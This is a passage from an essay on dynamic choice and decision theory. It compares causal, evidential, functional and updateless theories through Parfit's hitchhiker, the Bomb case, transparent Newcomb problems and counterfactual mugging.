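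The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* nevertheless favours sophisticated choice, because it is hard to say what it would mean to choose against one's preferences for the sake of a plan. If the traveller cares about keeping to her plans, her utilities should already include that, so she prefers to pay. If the plan has settled what she will do, she makes no choice in town. A resolute theorist needs a third possibility, in which the traveller is free to refuse, would do better by refusing, and yet rationally ought to pay.

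McClennen and David Gauthier supply one by changing what counts as rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that, in their view, a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves their concerns and acts accordingly, even when another act would serve those concerns better. They apply this view to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You needn't drink it to keep the money. Gauthier and McClennen say that if you did well to form the plan, you should drink the toxin.

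Many people find that absurd. The desert case is easier for them because the driver cares about what the traveller will actually do, whereas the billionaire rewards only the intention to drink. Someone who sincerely intended to drink and then changed her mind would be rich and healthy. The driver asks whether the traveller has really thought it through, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will think another in town.

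Michael Bratman's version of resoluteness is more cautious. He thinks there is rational pressure to keep to a sound plan, and that a planner should consider how she will view her choice when the plan ends. Somebody who keeps spending what she meant to save for retirement will regret it. But a traveller who reaches town and refuses to pay has nothing to regret, so Bratman's test doesn't seem to require her to pay.

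Resolute and updateless agents both pay in the original case, but for different reasons. Suppose instead that the traveller is unconscious when the driver finds her. He studies her face, concludes that she would pay if she knew the facts, and takes her to town, where she wakes up and learns what happened. She never made a plan to pay, so resoluteness gives her no reason to do so. An updateless agent still pays, because paying was the best policy whether or not she ever thought about it.

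### Whether the plan and the act must agree

An agent is dynamically consistent if she later carries out the plan she earlier judged best. In Schwarz's more precise version, every rationally choosable plan is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all the possible plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each point of choice. For a CDT agent in the desert, paying is choosable, since picking that plan would get her the lift, but it isn't implementable. Schwarz considers only sequences in which the agent learns nothing relevant along the way. The hitchhiker case comes close to this if the driver never errs and the traveller is certain that she will follow her plan, because she then fully expects to reach town.

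The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends a narrower principle, for problems in which the agent has only one real choice. If she can rationally decide in advance to do something on reaching some point, doing it must still be rational when she gets there. Without the bond, the hitchhiker's problem is such a problem, because the traveller can't control her face and her only real choice is in town. The idea is that "What should I do if I get to town?" and "I'm in town; what should I do?" are the same question.

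Weatherson's principle rules out rationally deciding to pay and then rationally refusing, but it doesn't settle whether the decision to pay or the later refusal is irrational. A UDT agent satisfies it by planning to pay and then paying. A CDT agent can satisfy it by planning to refuse, on the grounds that refusing is better if she supposes herself in town, but she then dies. Weatherson combines the principle with other assumptions to argue for a version of causal decision theory. He accepts that violating it doesn't expose people to a sure loss, so he criticizes violators only for being inconsistent.

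Resolute theorists deny that the two questions are the same. They think the earlier one is about a whole gamble, including the parts that will turn out not to happen, and the later one is only about what remains of it. A lottery devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows why someone might think this. A woman holds one of 100 tickets. If her ticket is numbered 1 to 34, she must choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 unless her number is 1, in which case it pays nothing. Tickets 35 to 100 also pay $2,400 in one version of the lottery and nothing in the other.

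In the first version, many people would plan to take the certain $2,400, because it guarantees the money whichever ticket they hold. In the second, they would plan to gamble, because they will probably get nothing either way, and a 33% chance of $2,500 looks better than a 34% chance of $2,400. But once the woman knows that her ticket is among the first 34, she faces the same choice in both versions. If she considers only what lies ahead, she has to abandon one of her plans. A resolute chooser can keep both, because she evaluated each plan across all the tickets, including those she turned out not to hold.

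An expected-utility maximiser never prefers both of those plans, so she doesn't have this problem. The economist Peter Hammond showed that, among agents who plan by predicting their later choices, only expected-utility maximisers who update in the standard way can always carry out the plan they first judged best. The traveller is such an agent, yet she still abandons her best plan. This is consistent with Hammond's result because his decision trees contain nobody who responds to what the agent would do later. But since she maximises expected utility, a defence of resoluteness based on attitudes to risk doesn't apply to her. If she has a reason to pay, it comes from the driver's ability to foresee her choice.

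### A series of deciders

The philosopher Brian Hedden would not require the traveller's earlier and later selves to be consistent with each other. A requirement of rationality is synchronic if it concerns how things should be at one time, and diachronic if it concerns how they should be across time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic when a person can break it without breaking any synchronic one. Hedden thinks no requirement of rationality is irreducibly diachronic. In his view, what is rational or irrational is a time-slice of a person, which in the traveller's case is an agent-moment.

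In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden states two theses about belief and other attitudes. The attitudes you ought to have now don't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times, and your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times have the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. He acknowledges that this sounds strange, and begins with a physicist called Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational in a way that a roomful of physicists who disagree with each other doesn't. Hedden attributes this to the physicists having different evidence. If they had the same evidence, as Frank's time-slices do, they too would be required to agree.

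One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that destroys a woman in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is her. Hedden argues that we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence without settling that question, so rational requirements shouldn't mention personal identity. His other argument is that being rational means making sense from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

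Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, had already applied this view to action. A hiker who doubts that she can cross a flooded creek isn't irrational for walking on to look for a bridge, even if she could in fact have crossed. So what she ought to do must be within her control, and Hedden concludes that her options are only the decisions she can make at that moment. A sequence of acts spread over years is never one of her options, so it is never something she rationally ought or ought not to do.

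Hedden's example, adapted from Parfit, is a Russian nobleman of 20, a fervent leftist who knows that he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to give, whatever his other self does, but at both ages he would rather give nothing than have the two gifts cancel out. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two time-slices of the nobleman. Hedden says that the nobleman who makes both gifts has not acted irrationally over time, just as two prisoners who both defect have not acted irrationally as a pair.

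If the young man could settle his later choice by deciding now, and knew it, he would be irrational not to do so. Similarly, the traveller in the desert makes a mistake only if she could have made herself pay by deciding to. Hedden mentions the possible reply that a rational person must be able to bind herself in this way. Bratman and others who stress intentions might support it.

### Intending and binding

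An essay by DiGiovanni defends the time-slice view against objections from people who favour updatelessness. Most of it concerns Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but most of the arguments also apply to Parfit's hitchhiker. One objection is that the traveller in town shares her earlier self's values, so she should want them both to get the benefit of paying. DiGiovanni agrees that she wants this, but replies that she is certain the rescue has happened, and nothing she does now can make it more likely. If the plan fails, any blame belongs to the earlier self, who didn't bind her to pay.

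DiGiovanni says that if deciding in the desert really does fix what happens in town, the earlier self should decide to pay, and time-slice rationality is enough to explain why. But her intention to pay doesn't oblige her later self to do so, any more than her support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. She can't reply that her later self will pay because paying is rational, since whether it is rational is the point in dispute.

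Yet every action comes at least a moment after the intention to do it, so it may seem that nobody could act if intentions had no authority. DiGiovanni answers that in ordinary cases, either the person learns nothing relevant in between, or the intention triggers the behaviour and the person has nothing left to decide. The traveller in town, by contrast, has new information and still has a decision to make.

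People get their later selves to go to the gym and keep secrets. In DiGiovanni's view, this works because the later self finds it easier to stay at the gym than to go home, or would feel guilty about telling the secret. But he can't imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes than one when he can see the money in them. This explanation is less convincing for Parfit's hitchhiker, because most people would gladly pay a driver who had just saved their life. The problem has to exclude gratitude and honesty as motives for paying.

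A UDT agent will say that she is choosing a policy rather than an act, and that paying is the best policy. DiGiovanni replies that it is best only by the credences of someone who doesn't know whether the driver will take her, and that relying on those credences already assumes updatelessness. He is right, but insisting that she use her present credences assumes the opposite, so the exchange gives neither side a reason to change its view.

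He does accept that it might be good for the traveller in the desert to believe in updatelessness, since the belief could save her life. Time-slice rationality is a standard for choices and doesn't require people to believe in it. But people can keep believing in updatelessness when it no longer helps them. Some appeal to losses across time to support views about self-locating credence, even where there was no earlier self who would have wanted to bind anybody. Others may overestimate what their intentions can do, and keep a commitment to their own detriment even though it was never binding and so brought them no benefit.

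The time-slice view is about which selves decide together, and it is compatible with different supposition rules. A comment on DiGiovanni's essay describes a version of FDT restricted to time-slices. An agent following it would take one box in the standard Newcomb problem, because the prediction depends on the same computation as her choice. She would take both boxes if she could see what was in them, because her certainty about the contents would override that dependence. By the same reasoning, she would presumably refuse to pay the driver.

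### Paying for a bomb

Joe Carlsmith objects to this approach with an example. If he were stranded in the desert, he would gladly set up an elaborate and costly bomb that would blow off his arm in town if he didn't pay. He then asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. The sophisticated traveller gave up $200 for her bond, and she would have given up almost $999,000 more if the alternative was to go without one. Under her decision theory, she should spend money to stop herself from following it, which looks like a defect. Some researchers have turned this complaint into a formal test by asking when an agent would want to modify her later selves.

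DiGiovanni answers with another story. Your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in town. He is frail and harmless, and he demands that she burn $5. Nobody would wonder why she refuses. The story shows well how the choice in town looks to someone who regards a later self as another agent. But the comparison is fair only if the driver rescued you because he foresaw that your mother would burn the money, and once that is added, her refusal no longer seems so obviously right.

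A better defence comes from another of Parfit's stories, in which an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and will probably kill them all even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. While drugged, he begs the robber to kill his children, which is plainly irrational, but taking the drug was rational. So it can be rational to pay to become irrational, and a theory isn't refuted just because its followers would sometimes do so.

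The robber can recognise madness but might not recognise mere resolve, so the man may need the drug whatever decision theory he follows. The driver, by contrast, needs only to see that the traveller will pay, so the traveller can avoid the fee for a bond by being someone who pays without one. Carlsmith's complaint is therefore strong for anybody who expects a decision theory to serve a person over a whole life. A time-slice theorist will regard the fee as an ordinary cost of dealing with somebody else, like paying a lawyer to draw up a contract with a stranger.

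### Selves who want different things

Few people think Ulysses needed a better decision theory. He wanted to hear the sirens and then sail home, but he knew their song would make him want to stay, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz's original problem is similar. Suppose a man divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days he has to wait for it. Today he values $60 in ten days at 5.5 and $100 in twelve days at 7.7, so he plans to wait for the $100. On the tenth day, the $60 is worth 60 to him and the $100 only 33, so his preference has reversed even though he has learned nothing new.

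Both in the desert and in town, the traveller wants most to live and, after that, to keep her money. Her earlier and later selves differ only in what they know. When selves want different things, they may not agree on which plan is best, and dynamic consistency would then require the later self to follow the plan the earlier self prefers.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) asks whose values should count in such cases. In his example, Fernando can irreversibly commit now to giving 10% of his pension to effective charities when he retires. He wants to, but he knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew argues that Fernando should decide on behalf of a collective made up of his past, present and future selves, using a weighted average of their values.

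Some invented figures show how this works. Say that the present Fernando gives the charity plan a utility of 10 and the children's inheritance 4, and the retired Fernando gives them 2 and 9. If the present self has weight w and the later one has the rest, the options are worth:

- sign: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- don't sign: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Fernando should sign if w is more than 7/13, or about 0.54. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew's short statement of the view on Open for Debate, sets some limits on the weights. Future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves must get some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. The present self may give its own values a little extra weight. Beyond that, Pettigrew leaves the weights open.

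The calculation also requires a common scale for the two selves. Utilities represent a person's values equally well if we multiply them all by the same positive number, so the retired Fernando's preferences don't determine whether his figures should be 2 and 9 or 4 and 18. With the larger pair, Fernando should sign only if his present self has a weight above 0.7. Pettigrew therefore has to defend comparing utilities between selves, much as an economist has to defend comparing them between people.

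On Hedden's view, each Fernando should act on the values he has at the time, so the young man may bind the old one, and the old one may resent it. Pettigrew's collective gives the young man a reason to hesitate. But it doesn't help the traveller in the desert, because her two selves have the same utilities, and averaging them leaves them unchanged whatever the weights. Her choice in town would change only if the selves also pooled their credences, and she has no obvious reason to average her current credences with those she had when she knew less.

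## Choosing when the prediction is in plain sight

When the traveller reached town, she could tell what the driver had predicted. Gary Drescher's 2006 version of Newcomb's problem gives the chooser the same knowledge by making both boxes transparent. One box contains $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the other if he predicted that the chooser would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, and otherwise he left it empty. He is right 99% of the time, and in this case the chooser sees the $1,000,000 in the box.

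A CDT agent expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking only the large one, so she takes both. An EDT agent who updates on what she sees gets the same figures, because her choice is no longer evidence about money she can already see. The predictor can foresee this, so agents of either kind nearly always find the large box empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor bases its prediction on what she will do while wearing it, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, which is worth $990,000 to her, compared with $11,000 if she looks. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing the boxes.

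An FDT agent doesn't condition on having seen the million. Instead, she intervenes on the output of her procedure when the input is a full box. If the large box turned out to be empty, she would take both. Her options are worth:

- leave the $1,000: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
- take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

She leaves the $1,000. To evaluate taking both, she has to imagine that the large box is probably empty, even though she can see that it is full. A UDT agent uses her earlier credences, gets the same figures, and also leaves the $1,000.

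Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 is equivalent to paying the driver who rescued the traveller, yet many people would pay him and still take both boxes. They suggest that the presentation sways people, since one story puts the money in front of you while the other has you imagine dying in the desert and then betraying the man who saved you. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But that also weakens their own argument from the hitchhiker case, since people may want to pay the driver only out of gratitude.

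### A bomb on the left

In MacAskill's Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the agent has no reason for gratitude, and FDT's recommendation is fatal. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice. He put the bomb in the left-hand box if he predicted that she would take the right-hand one, and otherwise put nothing in it. He errs once in 10^24 cases, and his note says that he expected her to go right. She is happy, she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

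Let V be the value of her life in dollars. Judged before she sees anything, the two ways of responding to a bomb cost:

- go right: about $100
- go left: V ÷ 10^24

If her life is worth $10 million, going left has an expected cost of 10^-17 dollars, so FDT and UDT both recommend it. The costs are equal when V is 10^26 dollars, roughly what the world economy would produce in a trillion years at its present size. Only someone who values her life above that figure should go right according to these theories. (Dollars are an odd unit for the last person in the universe, but any small inconvenience would do in place of the $100.)

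Once she sees the bomb, going left costs her $10 million and going right costs $100. CDT and EDT both recommend going right.

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility, and she doesn't need to calculate expected utilities. FDT violates this principle when it tells her to burn. A Bayesian might reply that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would support his objection equally well.

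Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a recommendation of this kind. In their example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000, and she makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. The agent refuses even after receiving the threat, when it knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that it will lose the full $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

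Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls such recommendations "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

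### An event that should almost never happen

Defenders of FDT often reply that the Bomb describes an event that almost never happens. Someone who would go left on seeing a bomb has one chance in 10^24 of seeing it, and a theory whose recommendations are bad so rarely may still be a very good one.

But the event is improbable only for people who would go left. Someone who would go right should expect to find a bomb and a note, and finding them means the predictor was right again. The woman can't tell whether anything improbable has happened until she knows which way she will go.

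The objection also works with a higher error rate. If a life is worth $10 million, FDT recommends going left whenever the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 cases. Suppose he errs once in a million, and ten million FDT agents face the boxes. About ten of them find a bomb and burn to death. The others save $100 each, or about $1 billion in total, while the ten lives are worth $100 million by the agents' own valuation. The policy still comes out ahead, but about ten people see the bomb before they choose, and they are harder to dismiss as impossible.

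Schwarz gives a case that involves nothing improbable. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably not have had him, so FDT tells him to have them. He exists whatever he decides, and Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents. A defender of FDT could answer that a family of CDT agents would have died out a generation earlier. That is true, but the son isn't choosing whether his family ever existed.

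### Whether she might be the simulation

The predictor simulated the woman, so perhaps she can't be sure that she is the real one. This reply depends on what the simulated woman saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. A commenter on his essay considers both possibilities.

If the simulated woman saw no bomb, she would have gone left. The real woman's response to a bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, so UDT tells her to go right, which is unobjectionable.

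If the simulated woman also saw a bomb, a woman who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, going left kills her, so she should go right. UDT can't give this answer, because it assigns utilities to complete histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thinks this makes UDT hard to apply to human beings, who plausibly do care about themselves in this way.

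A CDT agent who cares about the real woman might go left or right, depending on which she expects to do. If she expects to go right, the real and simulated women both see a bomb, so by the thirder rule she is equally likely to be either. Going left would then be as likely to kill the real woman as to save her $100, so she goes right. If she expects to go left, a real woman would almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation. Going right would make the predictor plant a bomb, and she thinks this would kill the real woman, because she holds fixed that the real woman goes left. So she goes left. As with the absent-minded driver, a CDT agent has no way to compare the two plans as wholes.

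### Judging the policy

If the woman knows that she is real, that the bomb is there, and that going left will kill her, the reply about the simulation no longer applies. The reply about improbability may explain why we needn't worry much about the case, but it gives her no reason to go left. In a later discussion of Bomb, one commenter suggested that she should assume she is simulated, but a supporter of FDT admitted that this doesn't explain what to do, or why, if you really are in the situation.

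The stipulation doesn't affect Abram Demski's reply. He argues that we should measure an agent's success by her expected utility before she observes anything, using the credences that define the problem. In his view, a decision problem should always come with a definite account of how agents come to be in it, and we should judge them by how well they do across everything that could happen to them in that process. The Bomb's description includes a predictor who nearly always leaves the left-hand box empty for people who would go left, and those people do better than people who would go right.

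MacAskill objects that it would be absurd to go by earlier credences in ordinary life. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after trying both you know you prefer hummus. By your earlier credences, he says, the avocado sandwich is the better choice. Demski correctly answers that we should compare policies rather than sandwiches. Before you tasted them, the best policy was to choose whichever you turned out to prefer, and under that policy you choose hummus.

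A defender of FDT could also compare the woman to a gambler who takes an excellent bet and loses. We wouldn't call the bet irrational just because he lost. But the gambler can't get his stake back, whereas the woman is still alive and can stay alive by paying $100.

The two sides also disagree about what FDT's success in these problems shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that the parent's preference depends on what the parent knows. If he didn't know what was in the boxes, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he did know and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. Schwarz similarly notes that people who follow CDT leave with more, both among those who see a million in the large box and among those who see that it is empty. FDT agents do better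 only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets to see the million.

So the Bomb doesn't show that FDT is inconsistent. The forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends the theory on the grounds that the agent and the predictor depend on the same procedure, and anyone who lets that dependence override what she can see will accept the result. Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to cases other than the Bomb. The traveller in town and the woman who sees the million are both certain of everything that matters, so under the principle both should keep the extra $1,000. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay has already rejected the principle.

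There is still a reason to treat the cases differently. The traveller is alive because she is someone who pays, and the woman with the transparent boxes gets her million because she is someone who leaves the $1,000. Each gives up a small part of what she gained from her policy. The woman who sees the bomb has gained nothing from being someone who goes left, because all the benefit would have gone to versions of her who found no bomb, and they don't exist.

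### Keeping faith with an earlier self

MacAskill thinks FDT's defenders have confused what it is right to do with what kind of person it is best to be. His alternative, "Global CDT", evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their expected effects. On this view, it may be best to be a person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, although each act of cooperating is a mistake. Similarly, the woman acts correctly if she goes right, even if she would have done better to be someone who goes left.

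Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, also separates the two questions, but wants the woman to go left. (LessWrong is the forum where UDT first appeared.) Schmied starts by observing that people who expect blackmail would like to commit in advance to refusing. He proposes making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Somebody who has made this "great commitment" pays the driver and refuses to pay the blackmailer. She acts out of loyalty to her past self, so she can agree with causal theorists that these acts are irrational, and she needn't believe that she controls the past.

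Schmied rewrites the Bomb case so that the predictor bases its prediction on what the woman would do if she saw a bomb, and taking the right-hand box means a few hours of cleaning up glitter. He imagines her weeping, reaching for the right-hand box, and finding that she can't take it because she would hate herself for the betrayal. He thinks it is an empirical question whether a real person could keep the commitment when it means burning. He is surely right that this woman is easier to understand than one who believes burning maximises her utility.

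But her feelings raise a problem that also came up for resolute travellers. If she would rather die than betray her past self, her utilities should include that, and she should then go left according to CDT, even without a theory of commitment. Schwarz recommends a similar approach for more ordinary cases, in which a CDT agent with enough pride refuses to pay blackmailers and one who cares about her twin cooperates. If the woman doesn't value this loyalty, she is knowingly doing what is worse by her own values. Schmied accepts this and describes commitment theory as the study of how to make our future selves irrational.

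Wei Dai objects to the proposal for that reason. He doesn't want to concede the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a more elegant theory on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replies that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. He also doesn't think his framing ultimately works, because questions about what is real can't be avoided. He offers it mainly as a way for the two camps to agree about what to do before they argue about why.

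### A commitment nobody made

Schmied claims that commitment theory gives the same practical recommendations as FDT. This is plausible for someone who made the great commitment long ago. She didn't need to imagine a bomb at the time, because the commitment is general and she can work out later what it covers.

The recommendations can differ if she made her commitment too late. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would give up CDT for future problems but keep it for any already under way. The predictor in the Bomb is long dead, and he may have run his simulation before the woman made her commitment. If he did, committing to go left could not cause him to leave the box empty, and CDT gives her no reason to include his boxes in it. An EDT agent who hadn't yet looked would include them, because making the commitment would be good news about what he had predicted.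 So what the great commitment covers depends on the decision theory of the person who makes it. Schmied answers that practically nobody has predicted human beings accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true of actual people, but the Bomb stipulates a predictor who has.

Suppose instead that she never made any commitment, so she has no promise to keep. Under FDT, she should still go left. The same point came up in the comments on MacAskill's essay, where one commenter argued that even a selfish woman would want to bind herself to go left before she opened her eyes. Another replied that she hadn't done so, and that it was therefore rational for her to go right.

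If the woman came into existence a moment ago, in front of the boxes, with the bomb already in view, she has no past self. She can't be carrying out an earlier plan, and neither can the traveller who was unconscious when the driver found her. FDT and UDT still tell the woman to go left.

A participant in the discussion of Schmied's post suggests restoring the agreement by imagining that the agent made the commitment before she learned that she would face the problem. Under commitment theory, even the newly created woman should then go left, provided that the imagined commitment also comes before the prediction or that she reasons as an EDT agent does. But she is then following the policy that a less informed self would have chosen, had there been one, which is updateless evaluation. Loyalty might lead someone to keep a promise she remembers making, but it can't explain why this woman should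 burn to death, since nobody made the commitment.

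## Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

A woman who goes left in the Bomb dies by following a policy that has brought her nothing. Counterfactual mugging has a similar structure, but the stakes are small and a fair coin replaces the predictor's rare mistake. The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), and Demski and colleagues state it with smaller sums. An honest predictor who is never wrong about a woman tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks her for $10. If it lands tails, he predicts whether she would have paid after heads, and gives her $100 only if she would have. He explains this to her, tells her the coin landed heads, and asks for the $10.

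Nesov's own example uses $100 and $10,000, and it rules out several easy reasons for paying. The woman first hears of the game after the toss, so she can't have signed a contract to pay. She will never meet the predictor again. The coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the branches of reality described by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so she can't tell herself that another version of her is collecting the money.

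### Before and after the toss

Judged before the toss, the two ways of responding to heads are worth:

- pay: ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45
- refuse: $0

Once she knows that the coin landed heads, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. A CDT agent refuses because paying would have no good effects. An EDT agent took one box and cooperated with her twin because those choices were evidence about something she didn't know. Here she already knows that she lost the toss, so she refuses too. The traveller in town had already got her lift, and the woman with the transparent boxes could see her million, but this woman would get nothing for her $10.

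If either agent heard about the game before the toss, she would spend up to $45 on a way to bind herself to pay. Even after refusing once, she would bind herself for any later toss. The theories disagree only about a mugging that is already under way.

### The first version of UDT

Wei Dai proposed UDT a few months after Nesov's post. Demski and colleagues write the first version, UDT 1.0, as

π\*(o) = the action a in A_o that maximises E_p(u | π\*(o) = a)

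Here o is what the agent observes, in this case the predictor's request after heads, and A_o is the set of actions then open to her, paying and refusing. Her policy is π\*, so π\*(o) is her response to o. Her utility is u, and E_p is the expected value under p, her credences before she observed anything. The part after the bar is the supposition "my response to this observation is a", which she can consider before working out what her response will be.

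An EDT agent who updates would maximise E_p(u | o, π\*(o) = a) instead. Conditioning on o removes every world in which the coin landed tails, so paying is worth −10 and refusing 0, and she refuses. Without that condition, each side of the coin keeps its probability of one half, so paying is worth 45 and refusing 0, and the agent pays. An FDT agent doesn't condition on what she has seen either, and she also pays.

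*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the agent as a program S that takes its memories and sensory data as an input X and returns an output. The agent considers what would follow logically, in all the programs it cares about, if S gave one output on X rather than another. Dai writes the mugging as a short program that can run with either side of the coin. On heads it calls S, and on tails it calls a predictor that examines S. The agent uses what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" to estimate how its output bears on the predictor's.

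The predictor therefore doesn't have to be perfect. If deciding to pay increases by d the probability that he expects payment, the expected gain is ½ × 100 × d and the expected cost is ½ × 10. Paying is better when d is above 0.1, which is the case if he is right more than 55% of the time about both payers and refusers.

In the tails world nobody asks the woman for anything, so her tails self makes no choice. What varies with her choice is the predictor's model of her heads self, which might be a complete simulation of her. The scope of her decision thus includes a chooser in a branch that never occurred. The twins' scope contained two people who both exist, and the driver's contained moments on a single trip. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) expresses the idea boldly by saying that you are all your copies at once. Her choice affects both worlds, and learning which one she is in doesn't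 change their weights. (UDT 1.0 still optimises one response at a time, while a later version, UDT 1.1, optimises the whole policy.)

### What the predictor takes into account

An agent who never updates can still behave as if it learns. Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent states a probability of red before each draw, and its score rewards accurate probabilities. Across all possible orders of draws, the best plan is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same figures, but the UDT agent gets them from a plan that specifies what to say after each possible sequence of draws.

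Demski and colleagues change the mugging to give the woman a similar opportunity to learn. The coin now has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the predictor lets her watch some demonstration flips. If she sees k heads in n flips, her credence that the next flip will land heads should be (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose first that the predictor takes these flips into account. After tails, he asks only what she would have done after heads if she had seen the same demonstration. If her credence in heads after the demonstration is h, then paying is worth

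100 × (1 − h) − 10 × h = 100 − 110h

This is positive when h is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight flips, h is 9/10 and she pays. After nine heads in nine flips, h is 10/11 and she is indifferent. After ten heads in ten flips, h is 11/12 and she refuses.

Now suppose the predictor ignores which flips she actually saw. After tails, he considers every demonstration she might have watched, and gives her the $100 with probability equal to the total probability that she would pay. If a run of flips had probability P beforehand, being willing to pay after that run raises her chance of a reward by P whenever the final toss is tails. The coin is fair on average, so this is worth ½ × 100 × P = 50P. It costs at most 10P, even if the run makes heads almost certain. She should therefore pay after any run, including a thousand heads in a row.

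So a UDT agent acts on a piece of information exactly when the predictor holds it fixed in his reasoning about her. If he holds the demonstration fixed, what she would do after ten heads has no effect on her winnings after a mixed run, and she can treat each run separately. If he averages over demonstrations, her choice after one run can affect her winnings after another, so she has to consider the runs together. He never holds the final toss fixed, because after tails he always asks what she would have done after heads.

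Her choice therefore depends on facts about his methods that she may not know. Suppose she has seen 98 heads in 98 flips, so h is 0.99. In proportion to how often she would see such a run, paying costs $9.90 and earns $1 if he takes the flips into account or $50 if he ignores them. She should pay if her credence that he ignores them is above about 18%.

A comment on Nesov's post raises a harder question about her starting credences. Imagine another predictor who gives $100 to people who would refuse the mugger, and let p be the probability that she meets him rather than the mugger. With the present figures, being someone who pays is worth 45 × (1 − p) and being someone who refuses is worth 100p, so she should pay only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. Under UDT, she can't use the fact that the mugger is the one standing in front of her, because that would mean updating on it. If she had started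 out thinking the two equally likely, she would refuse under UDT. The usual statement of the problem avoids this by including only the mugger in her starting credences. Outside a thought experiment, she would have to estimate how common each kind of predictor is.

### Alice, Bob and Clare

*You're Not One "You"* replaces the woman with three people. Alice accepts a coin toss that affects Bob and Clare. If it lands one way, somebody asks Clare for $1. If it lands the other way, Bob gets $2, provided a predictor thinks Clare would have paid. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. For Alice, Clare's willingness to pay is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, so she hopes Clare will pay, and so does Bob. Clare would lose a dollar and get nothing, so she refuses, and nobody would call her irrational.

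The post argues that a single person's selves before the toss, after a win and after a loss are related much as Alice, Bob and Clare are, although they resemble one another more closely. If each self wants the best for the people she may still become, the self before the toss cares about people who see heads and people who see tails, while the self after heads cares only about people who saw heads. These two selves can disagree without either being mistaken. Paying to bind a later self is then an ordinary cost of dealing with somebody else, as time-slice theorists also hold.

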